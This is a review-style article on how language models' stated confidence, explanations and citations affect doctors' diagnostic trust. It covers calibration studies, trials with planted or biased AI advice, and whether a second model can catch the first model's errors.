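The researchers scored lists of ten diagnoses that GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2 had produced in 2023 for 392 published cases. Correct diagnoses had a median perplexity of 43 and incorrect ones 133, but the two groups overlapped a great deal (AUC 0.666). When a list contained the correct diagnosis, that diagnosis had the lowest perplexity only about a quarter of the time.

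Sorting the lists by perplexity would have made them worse. GPT-4 had put the correct diagnosis first in 214 of the 392 cases, and sorting would have put it first in only 82. One likely reason is that perplexity also reflects how common a phrase is, so a familiar disease name can score well regardless of the patient. Some of these case reports may also have been in the small model's training data.

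| Warning sign | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number (Li and colleagues) | Four abdominal diseases, some findings withheld | 0.69–0.77 |
| Computed probability (Zhang and colleagues) | Seven diseases, simulated patients | 0.75 |
| Assured wording in the reasoning (Zhang and colleagues) | The same patients | 0.79 |
| Agreement across five runs (Zhang and colleagues) | The same patients | 0.86 |
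| Agreement across five runs (Zhang and colleagues) | Harder published cases | 0.72 |
| Perplexity (Hirosawa and colleagues) | Published cases, every diagnosis on each list | 0.67 |

Only the three results from the same simulated patients can be compared directly, and agreement performed best among them. Perplexity was tested on a harder task than the others, because many of the wrong diagnoses on a list are reasonable alternatives.

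### Training a model to know when it is unsure

In April 2026, Zhan, Tan and colleagues reported in *From Answers to Arguments* that confident errors fell sharply after they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three stages. The model first learned to list the facts of a case and the possible diagnoses, then to argue for the leading diagnosis and against the others, and finally to give a final diagnosis with low, medium or high confidence and note what information was missing. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the training examples, and language models judged them and picked the best ones.

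The comparison model learned from the same finished examples in a single stage. It gave wrong answers with high confidence in 17.4% of attempts, compared with 3.1% for the model trained in stages. Its high-confidence answers were correct 35.2% of the time, compared with 82.2% for the model trained in stages.

The test was small, with 50 cases run five times each. The new model expressed high confidence in only 43 of 250 attempts (17.2%), and these could have come from as few as nine patients. Some of the improvement came from expressing high confidence less often than the comparison model, which did so 67 times. If the new model's high-confidence answers had been no more accurate than the comparison model's, confident errors would still have fallen to about 11%. The remaining drop, from 11% to 3%, came from better selection of which answers to give with high confidence. The new model still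 diagnosed poorly, with an overall accuracy of 37.3%.

Li and colleagues trained larger models on incomplete cases. Their method, SuffiCE, adjusts a model until its confidence matches how often it was right in the ten attempts. On the emergency patients, the AUC rose to between 0.82 and 0.86. On cases from the US licensing examination, 74% of the answers in the most confident half were correct, compared with 63% when the researchers ranked the answers by the confidence the model stated.

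For the newborn boy, the trained model's confidence was 50% from the history, 51% with the X-ray and 97% with the biopsy. The 50% is still too high, since the model was right in only two of ten attempts, but the jump in confidence now comes with the biopsy, which settles the diagnosis. Training on complete cases alone worked less well, which suggests that a model has to be trained on incomplete cases to learn what is missing. Even after training, changes in confidence correlated only loosely with changes in accuracy on the emergency patients (0.39 to 0.47). Nobody has tried the method in a clinic.

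A model could also ask for the missing information. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes BODHI, a framework from Maximin Lange and colleagues that encourages this. With BODHI, one model asked an appropriate clarifying question 97% of the time, up from less than 8%, though only on vignettes. A request for a travel history may be more useful to a doctor than a lower stated confidence, because it shows what to do next.

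### Newer models, and infections

Calibration has improved between some generations of models. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they sent a second message asking the model to rate its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100.

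| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

GPT-5's calibration error is half that of the older GPT-4o. Tahermazandarani and colleagues found a similar difference on their unaltered questions, with 0.040 for GPT-5 and 0.119 for GPT-4o. But more accurate models aren't always better calibrated. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy and fifth in calibration. An error of 0.10 also doesn't necessarily mean confidently wrong advice in at least one decision in ten, although Boie and colleagues argue that it does. A model that states too little confidence can have the same error without giving any confidently wrong advice.

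GPT-5 did well on ordinary questions, but its calibration error was 0.600 on questions without a correct option. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. A low error on examination questions would not show that these models become less confident when a patient's results are missing.

None of them reports a calibration error for infectious disease either. An overall figure is a poor substitute, because Boie and colleagues found that the average error ranged from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. The closest evidence is Zhang and colleagues' finding that all five models they compared diagnosed pneumonia less accurately than any other condition, even with the full history available.

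## Doctors shown wrong advice: three experiments on trust

A model's stated confidence is often little help in spotting a wrong answer, so doctors have to notice the mistake some other way. Three experiments measured how well they do this. In Lahore, researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's advice about invented patients. A University of Michigan team deliberately biased a model that reads chest X-rays and showed its predictions to clinicians who had to decide, among other things, whether a patient had pneumonia. The third experiment tested CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites its sources. Its answers contained no planted errors, so doctors saw only the mistakes CORA made on its own.

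### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the first trial, which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) led from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult or ignore a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each one. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

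| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the second group's vignettes came with sound advice. If those doctors matched the other group on the three unaltered vignettes, they scored only about 62% on the altered ones, 23 points below the other group. That would mean about 19 fewer correct top diagnoses on 66 altered vignettes.

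About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the errors had no effect on the rest, the loss among those who consulted it was closer to 33 points.

The two rows of the table largely measure the same thing. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry record, gives up to 18 points for the top diagnosis and at most one for each smaller item, such as a supporting finding. An earlier plan, *Trust or Verify?*, gave the top diagnosis only two points. If doctors listed one supporting and one opposing finding for each of three diagnoses, the top diagnosis was worth 18 of 30 points under the later plan and two of 23 under the earlier one. A doctor who picked the wrong disease but reasoned well about the alternatives would have lost far fewer points under the earlier plan.

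The gap between the groups also includes the benefit of good advice. The comparison group had ChatGPT's help too, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. Good advice would supply a diagnosis that a doctor would have missed unaided, and bad advice would not. This widens the gap even though the bad advice didn't lead the doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. The benefit can be large. In another trial by Qazi's team, 58 physicians with 20 hours of training scored 71% on average with GPT-4o and 43% with ordinary online resources, according to LUMS.

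The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor had it. It shows only that wrong advice could still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. Neither the registry record nor the trial's abstract names the six diagnoses, so it is unclear whether any of the patients had an infection.

### What planted errors can show about natural ones

The researchers planted the errors and chose at random which doctors saw them, so the wrong recommendations are the most likely cause of the gap. With natural errors, it is much harder to separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the cases that models get wrong.

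But that difficulty is also part of why natural errors are dangerous. The doctors with unaltered advice got nine out of ten top diagnoses right, which suggests that the researchers planted their errors in cases ChatGPT had handled well. A model is more likely to make its own errors in cases with misleading findings, where the doctor is also less able to object. The registry record describes the planted errors as subtle but ones that trained doctors could identify. Grok's advice about the patient with fungal pneumonia might not fit that description, since even the experts' criteria conflict on the diagnosis.

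*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes an experiment in which the unsafe recommendations were deliberately extreme, so that they would be easy to spot. The researchers wanted to find a lower limit on how often doctors follow dangerous advice, and thought borderline advice might give different results.

Planted errors could also exaggerate the problem if researchers choose more tempting mistakes than a model would make. They could understate it if a planted error contradicts the text around it, because a model that gets a diagnosis wrong usually writes reasons to match.

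The error rate was also artificial. Three of the six recommendations were wrong, which would give an attentive doctor good reason to become suspicious. On a ward, errors would probably be rarer and doctors less alert to them. The Lahore result is therefore an estimate of the harm a wrong recommendation does when it occurs. The total harm in practice would also depend on how often the model errs, which the trial did not measure.

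### A biased model and its heatmaps

The Michigan experiment included a baseline without AI, and one of its three diagnoses, pneumonia, was an infection. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians reviewed vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't get enough oxygen into the blood. Each vignette included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were causes.

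The clinicians assessed two patients without AI and then six with predictions from an image model, which analyses X-rays and writes no text. The model gave each disease a score from 0 to 100, according to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*. The predictions for three patients came from a standard version of the model, and those for the other three came from deliberately biased versions. One biased version tended to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and another overstated the likelihood of heart failure in people with obesity.

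Half the clinicians also saw an explanation whenever a score reached 50. It was a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (all clinicians) | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

If each judgement is treated as a yes-or-no question, random guessing would be right half the time. The clinicians' accuracy was 23 percentage points above that without AI, but only about 12 points above it with the biased model.

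The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss in accuracy came from clinicians accepting diagnoses of diseases the patients didn't have. A false diagnosis of pneumonia can lead to needless antibiotics and, if the real cause is heart failure, can delay the drugs that remove fluid from the lungs. Clinicians chose the correct treatment 70.3% of the time without AI and 55.1% with the biased model.

### Why the heatmaps didn't help

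The researchers had designed the biased model's heatmaps to look obviously wrong. Michael Sjoding, one of them, told Axios (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023) that when the model predicted heart failure because a patient was overweight, the map highlighted body fat. For patients over 80, it highlighted signs such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. Jabbour expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the prediction, and was surprised when they didn't.

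The map marks the bones, but the clinician has to work out that the model is estimating the patient's age from them and using age as a shortcut for diagnosing pneumonia. In Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour similarly says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Many participants lacked the background for this. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics, and none were radiologists.

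Heatmaps raised accuracy with the biased model by 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A gain of 7.2 points would have recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the bias. It is therefore very unlikely that heatmaps restored all of the lost accuracy, but they may have restored a useful part of it.

Heatmaps have worked better elsewhere. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists using AI to find lung lesions on X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw heatmaps. The difference in tasks may explain this. A lesion is in a particular place, so a radiologist can check the marked spot for one. Pneumonia and heart failure can both cloud large areas of the lungs, so marking the areas that influenced the model does little to distinguish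 them.

An explanation may also have little effect because the recommendation alone has persuaded the doctor. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that explanations did not significantly increase how closely doctors followed an AI's suggestion. Some of the doctors thought the factors the AI listed were physiologically implausible. The paper also cites a study of software for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations did not protect users from intentionally poor recommendations.

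### Reasons in words

Doctors can compare a language model's written explanation with the patient's findings. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations help doctors diagnose more accurately. The researchers gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases with scans, some of them infections such as tapeworm cysts in the liver. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The researchers left in GPT-4's own mistakes rather than inventing wrong advice.

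| Format of the advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Change in doctors' accuracy compared with working alone | How often doctors gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0–30.6% |
| Ranked list | 65% for the first diagnosis | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong.

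Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors detect and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Doctors who saw the reasoning gave the model's wrong diagnosis about as often as doctors who saw a single diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned in steps, which must explain part of the advantage of the doctors who saw the reasoning.

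The researchers also ran an analysis limited to cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. In these cases, doctors shown step-by-step reasoning were right 94.0% of the time, compared with 95.8% for the ranked list and 89.6% for the single diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect. However, this analysis excluded the cases in which the format made the most difference, and doctors shown step-by-step reasoning still did better when the researchers adjusted statistically for GPT-4's errors.

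The result for ranked lists is worrying because a differential diagnosis is supposed to keep doctors considering other possibilities. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diseases looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. With infections, the missing disease may be the one that needs a special test, as with the mould that two models left out after influenza. But GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases with the list and four with step-by-step reasoning, so the wrong answers did not all come from the same cases. Some may have been mistakes that radiologists would have made anyway.

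### Citations that seemed to support a wrong answer

CORA gives doctors a passage of text to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used an open language model, Llama-4 Scout, to build the version given to doctors. For each question, software searches a dermatology textbook and 72 clinical guidelines, then searches again with a new query if it hasn't found enough. It gives the ten best passages to the model, which answers the question and cites the passages it used.

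The 46 participants worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the physicians chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations. They marked whether each cited passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, then kept or changed their original choice.

Over the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The questions covered infections and other skin diseases, and accuracy rose in every category.

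A rise in accuracy doesn't show whether doctors can distinguish good advice from bad. Chanda and colleagues therefore used two measures of appropriate reliance, which count only the decisions where following the advice could make a difference:

relative AI reliance = wrong answers changed to CORA's right answer / all wrong answers for which CORA was right = 110/171 = 64.3%

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / all right answers for which CORA was wrong = 31/48 = 64.6%

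An ideal user would score 100% on both measures. A doctor who always followed CORA would score 100% and 0%, and one who always ignored it would score 0% and 100%. The physicians scored well above zero on both, so Chanda and colleagues conclude that they were not simply deferring to CORA.

The picture changes when the decisions are split by whether the physician had judged at least one citation to be supportive:

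| The physician's view of the citations | Switched from a wrong answer to CORA's right one | Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 cases when none did. After finding a supportive citation, they changed their minds almost as often after bad advice as after good. The last column adds up to 17, not 23, because in the other six cases physicians gave up a right answer that CORA had also given.

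A cited passage can be about the same subject as a wrong answer without supporting it. Suppose a model mistakes a bacterial skin infection for the rash of Lyme disease and cites a guideline that recommends doxycycline for Lyme disease. The guideline is genuine and the recommendation is correct, so a doctor who checks the citation will find that it does recommend the drug. But nothing in the guideline shows that this patient has Lyme disease. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verified.

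Trusting a citation was still reasonable in most cases. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians found a supportive citation and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. But citations failed as a signal on the few questions where a doctor most needed a warning.

### How far the 23 cases can be trusted

The finding about wrong answers with apparent support is based on 23 decisions. The 95% confidence interval for the share of right answers kept is 17% to 53%. The interval allows for the possibility that one physician made several of the decisions, but apparently not for several physicians seeing the same question. Most questions went to three physicians, so one misleading passage could account for three of the 15 right answers they gave up.

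The physicians also decided which citations were supportive after seeing CORA's answer, rather than being randomly assigned good or bad ones. A physician who was already wavering may have read the passage more generously, in which case doubt caused both the favourable rating and the change of answer. Difficult questions could also have led to both. The rating task may have influenced the result too, since it is awkward to mark a passage as supporting an answer and then immediately reject that answer.

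Other features of the experiment may have made wrong advice easier to resist than it would be in ordinary use. The physicians had to assess every citation before they could continue, which a busy doctor might not do. They also couldn't see where a passage came from, so the name of a famous textbook couldn't make a wrong answer more convincing. The researchers used only the questions, about 45% of the original set, for which the software classified the evidence it found as sufficient. Citations for the remaining questions would probably have been weaker, though doctors might have noticed that.

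The study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the citations, or whether the physicians would have corrected some answers just by thinking again. The counts suggest that thinking again contributed little. In 44 decisions, the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, and none of the physicians' final answers in these cases was right. But these questions were probably hard, and CORA's wrong answers may have discouraged further thought.

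The published counts also show how natural errors differ from planted ones:

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing the answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

Without CORA's help, the physicians did much worse on the questions it got wrong than on those it got right, so its errors tended to occur where they were least able to catch them. Planted errors would not follow this pattern unless the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases.

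### Answers with visible searches

Some newer systems show the searches, calculations and image analysis behind an answer. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing this work makes doctors' trust more accurate. Three US physicians compared answers to 315 cases that included images. The answers came from OpenAI's o3 with its tools visible, from o3 without tools and from the older GPT-4o. In 84.1% of cases, the physicians preferred the reasoning that showed tool use.

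The physicians also ranked the three answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. Yan and colleagues counted a first-place ranking as trust and any lower ranking as distrust.

| | o3 with visible tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that physicians trusted | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| Right answers that physicians distrusted | 4.6% | 52.9% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that visible tool use reduces both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust. The second row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because physicians could rank only one answer first in each case. When both versions of o3 were right and the physician preferred the one with tools, the other version's answer counted as distrusted, even if the physician would have been willing to use it.

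The first row matters more for patient safety, and it hardly changed. The counts are 49 of 205 wrong answers with tools and about 67 of 245 without, a difference that chance could easily produce. The ranking rule affects this row too, because physicians had to rank one answer first even when all three were wrong. They made no decisions about patients, so the experiment measured preference more than reliance. The experiment gives little reason to think that visible tools help doctors reject wrong answers. The main benefit of the tools was that o3 was right more often, in 34.9% of cases compared with about 22% without them.

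The physicians most often preferred the reasoning with tools because it cited guidelines and research (119 of 265 cases). But they sometimes noticed when a source didn't fit. In 15 of the 50 cases in which they rejected that reasoning, o3 had found evidence and then misapplied it.

### Fewer mistakes overall, and some new ones

Advice can raise a doctor's average accuracy and still cause mistakes that the doctor would not have made alone. The balance depends on how often the advice is wrong. If *e* is the share of cases with wrong advice, then:

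net change in accuracy = (1 − *e*) × gain from right advice − *e* × loss from wrong advice

The net change in accuracy is zero when *e*, the share of cases with wrong or biased advice, equals gain/(gain + loss). With CORA, right advice raised accuracy by 16.1 points and wrong advice lowered it by 18.5, so the benefit would disappear only if CORA were wrong about 47% of the time. It was wrong in 12.5% of decisions. In the Michigan experiment, the standard model raised accuracy by only 2.9 points without heatmaps and the biased model lowered it by 11.3, so the benefit would disappear if about 20% of patients got the biased predictions. This calculation isn't possible for the Lahore trial, which had no group without advice.

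These thresholds hold only if doctors would trust the advice just as much as it got worse, which is doubtful, and if all mistakes are equally harmful. With CORA, physicians corrected nearly five wrong answers for every right one they changed to a wrong one, so new mistakes would have to be almost five times as harmful, on average, as the corrected ones to cancel the benefit. That is possible with infections, if the advice mostly prevents unnecessary tests but occasionally leads a doctor to dismiss sepsis.

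A model may also help some patients while harming others. One biased towards pneumonia in the very old could improve a hospital's average while making diagnosis worse for nearly everyone over 80. According to AuntMinnie, Rohan Khera and colleagues wrote in an editorial on the Michigan experiment that deferring to a model can help patients where the model performs well and harm them where it doesn't.

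### Who changed their minds

None of the three experiments clearly shows which doctors are most at risk. The mammogram experiment is still the best evidence on experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that moderately experienced readers did almost as badly as beginners, with their accuracy falling from 81.3% to 24.8% when the suggestion was wrong. Only the very experienced readers did noticeably better.

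In the CORA study, a physician's opinion of the citations made a large difference. In the Michigan experiment, the participants had a median age of 34, and few had the training to notice that a heatmap highlighted the wrong part of an X-ray. Sjoding hopes that more specific training in using AI would help. The Lahore doctors had 20 hours of such training, including practice in evaluating answers, but wrong advice still made their performance considerably worse. A trial comparing trained with untrained doctors could show whether they would have done even worse without the training.

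Doctors' general impression of a model may not protect them from wrong advice either. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians evaluated case analyses by language models and by other physicians. They saw models with better benchmark scores as more capable, but the perceived differences shrank as the scores rose. Doctors may therefore find it hard to tell a very good model from a good one, even though the good one needs more checking.

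### Confidence, explanations and citations as causes of trust

A language model's answer can include a statement of confidence, reasons and citations, any of which might persuade a doctor. To find out which do, researchers have to vary each one separately while keeping the rest of the advice the same.

| Possible cause of trust | Did researchers assign it at random? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation itself | Yes, in Lahore (right or wrong advice) | Wrong advice lowered scores |
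| Heatmap | Yes, in the Michigan experiment | No significant protection from biased advice |
| Written reasons | Yes, with radiologists, but the diagnoses also varied | Ranked lists went with more acceptance of wrong diagnoses |
| Citations | No, physicians judged the support themselves | Apparent support went with more changes of mind, for better and for worse |
| Visible tools | No, physicians compared answers with and without them | Strong preference, little difference in trust of wrong answers |
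| Stated confidence | No | Not tested separately |

The Lahore trial shows that wrong advice from ChatGPT lowers doctors' scores, but it doesn't show why the doctors found the advice convincing. They may have responded to the confident tone, the reasons given or ChatGPT's reputation.

For citations, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to separate the causes. It would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, contradict it or only match its subject, and would include answers with no citation. Earlier research they cite found that people trusted answers more when the answers had citations, even randomly chosen ones. But the participants were not experts, and they reported how much they trusted the answers without making medical decisions.

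The largest gap in the evidence is how an AI's stated confidence affects doctors' trust. Every clinician who saw the Michigan model's predictions also saw its scores from 0 to 100, so the researchers couldn't compare decisions made with and without the scores. A high score for a disease the patient didn't have was itself the wrong advice, so they also couldn't separate the effect of the confidence from the effect of the advice. The closest test is a second trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences, which showed some doctors an accuracy rating and a coloured light beside ChatGPT's advice, but both came from other models' assessments, not ChatGPT's own confidence.

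## A second model as checker: a warning-light trial and tests of model panels

Doctors often can't tell from an answer's reasons or citations that it is wrong, but a second language model might detect the error. Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences tested this idea in a trial they posted online in June 2026. They gave 72 doctors with training in AI six vignettes each, along with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that the doctors could consult or ignore. As in the first Lahore trial, they had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

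One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it can be wrong. For each recommendation, they saw a percentage with a red, orange or green light. The researchers set the light by averaging the confidence ratings that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 gave the recommendation.

Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors who saw the accuracy figure and the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The figure and the light probably helped, but the true benefit could be anything from slight to large.

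The abstract of the Lahore University of Management Sciences trial gives one result for all six vignettes, with no separate figures for sound and faulty advice. If the whole gain came from the three vignettes with errors, the gain on those three would be about 15 points. But a 20-point gain on the faulty advice and a 5-point loss on the sound advice would produce almost the same average, and would mean that the warning light led some doctors to reject good advice.

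### An accuracy figure and a light in the same group

The same doctors saw both the accuracy figure and the light, so the trial can't show whether the figure or the light helped. The figure was the same for every vignette, so it couldn't show which recommendations were wrong, but it may have made doctors check all six more carefully. The light could direct their attention to particular recommendations.

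The difference matters because a hospital could display a fixed accuracy figure at almost no cost, whereas the light needs three more model ratings for every recommendation. A trial with four groups (neither, figure only, light only, both) could separate the two effects. A fifth group that saw random colours would show whether the models' ratings mattered, or whether any coloured light makes doctors check the recommendation more carefully.

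### When the light is wrong

The trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences sets out the rules for the colours. The light is red if the average confidence is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, and green only if all three models are 100% confident. Anything in between is orange.

Averaging can hide one model's low rating. Suppose ChatGPT's test accuracy is 85% and the three models rate a wrong recommendation at 95%, 95% and 70%. The average is 87%, so the light is orange even though one rating was well below 85%. Much of the sound advice would probably be orange too, because models seldom all state 100%, so the doctor would learn little from the colour. A green light on a wrong diagnosis could do more harm than no light, because it would look like confirmation from three separate systems.

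Red lights on sound advice are also a problem. If a light turned red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, 89% of its red lights would be justified in the trial, where half the advice was wrong. On a ward where only 5% of the advice was wrong, 30% would be justified, and doctors who kept finding nothing wrong might start to ignore the light. The researchers planned to compare the effect across colours, but the single overall score can't show the effect of a wrong colour.

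The planted errors were probably easier for the raters to catch than real errors on a ward would be. GPT-5.1 generated the advice and was also one of the three raters. When the researchers replaced its correct diagnosis with a wrong one, it could give the altered text a low rating because the text conflicted with its own answer. When GPT-5.1 itself makes a mistake, it is likely to rate that mistake highly. The other two models would then have to give ratings low enough to bring down the average, which they can do only if they don't make the same mistake.

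### Why it matters whether errors overlap

Suppose two models each misdiagnose a share *e* of patients, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the models always fail on the same patients. Then:

share of patients both models misdiagnose = *e*² + *r* × *e*(1 − *e*)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. The table shows the result if each model misdiagnoses 10% of patients, the two name the same wrong disease whenever both are wrong, and a doctor investigates only when they disagree.

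| Correlation | Both models wrong | First model's errors that the check misses | Patients flagged although the first model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% | 9.0% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 33% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% | 0% |

If the two models' errors are unrelated, the check misses a tenth of the first model's mistakes, but at a correlation of 0.5 it misses more than half. Because the models are equally accurate, half the flags are false alarms in every row that has flags. A disagreement is therefore a reason for the doctor to look again, but it doesn't show which model to believe.

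The assumption that both models, when wrong, give the same wrong diagnosis may make the check look worse than it is. If one model's wrong diagnosis is malaria and the other's is typhoid, the disagreement still alerts the doctor.

Engineers met this problem long before language models existed. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Some inputs are harder than others, just as an ambiguous case is hard for any reader.

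Amoei and colleagues also give a hypothetical example in which a doctor is wrong on 9.5% of 1,000 patients, a model is wrong on 7.5%, and both are wrong on 1.5%. By chance alone, both would be wrong on only about 0.7%. The general form of the formula gives a correlation of only about 0.10, yet that is enough to double the number of shared errors. The model would still be right on most of the patients the doctor got wrong.

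A hospital would need a very large number of cases to measure such an overlap. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a doctor and model whose errors were independent would pass this test in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits of 20,000. Few hospitals have 20,000 infections with a confirmed diagnosis to audit.

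### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) published the best-known measurement of how often models make the same mistakes, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random picks among the wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

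Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A doctor who picks the two most accurate models available may therefore get two that make similar mistakes.

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which is different from the correlation in the formula. If each model is wrong 10% of the time with a correlation of 0.5, and their wrong answers match in 60% of the cases both get wrong, the check misses a third of the first model's errors. It would miss 55% if those answers always matched. The matching rate can be higher than 60%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

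Three studies measured this correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine companies on a mixture of general questions and a harder set. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) had 15 open models judge whether claims were true.

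| Study | Task | Average correlation between errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | True or false claims | 0.25 |
| Kohli | Relations between sentences | 0.33–0.39 |
| Chen | General and harder questions | 0.38–0.46 |

None of these tasks is medical, and none of the studies reports a correlation for infections. If correlations fell in the same range for diagnosis, and each model were wrong about 10% of patients, a second model would miss between a third and a half of the first one's errors. It would miss fewer if the models often named different wrong diseases.

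In the case of fungal pneumonia after influenza, for example, a doctor who compared Grok 3's list of diagnoses with DeepSeek-R1's would not have found the mould on either, even though the two models were built by different companies in different countries.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. These are not comparable with the correlations in the table, because they are based on how far each forecast was off, and any unexpected event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face the same unexpected events, and their errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3.

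A model may work better paired with a person than with another model. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues, which used 2,133 vignettes and found that the models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled doctors' errors.

### Another company or a more accurate model

Choosing a checker from a different company has a small measured benefit. In Chen's tests, the correlation was 0.53 within a company and 0.46 between companies on the general questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on the harder ones.

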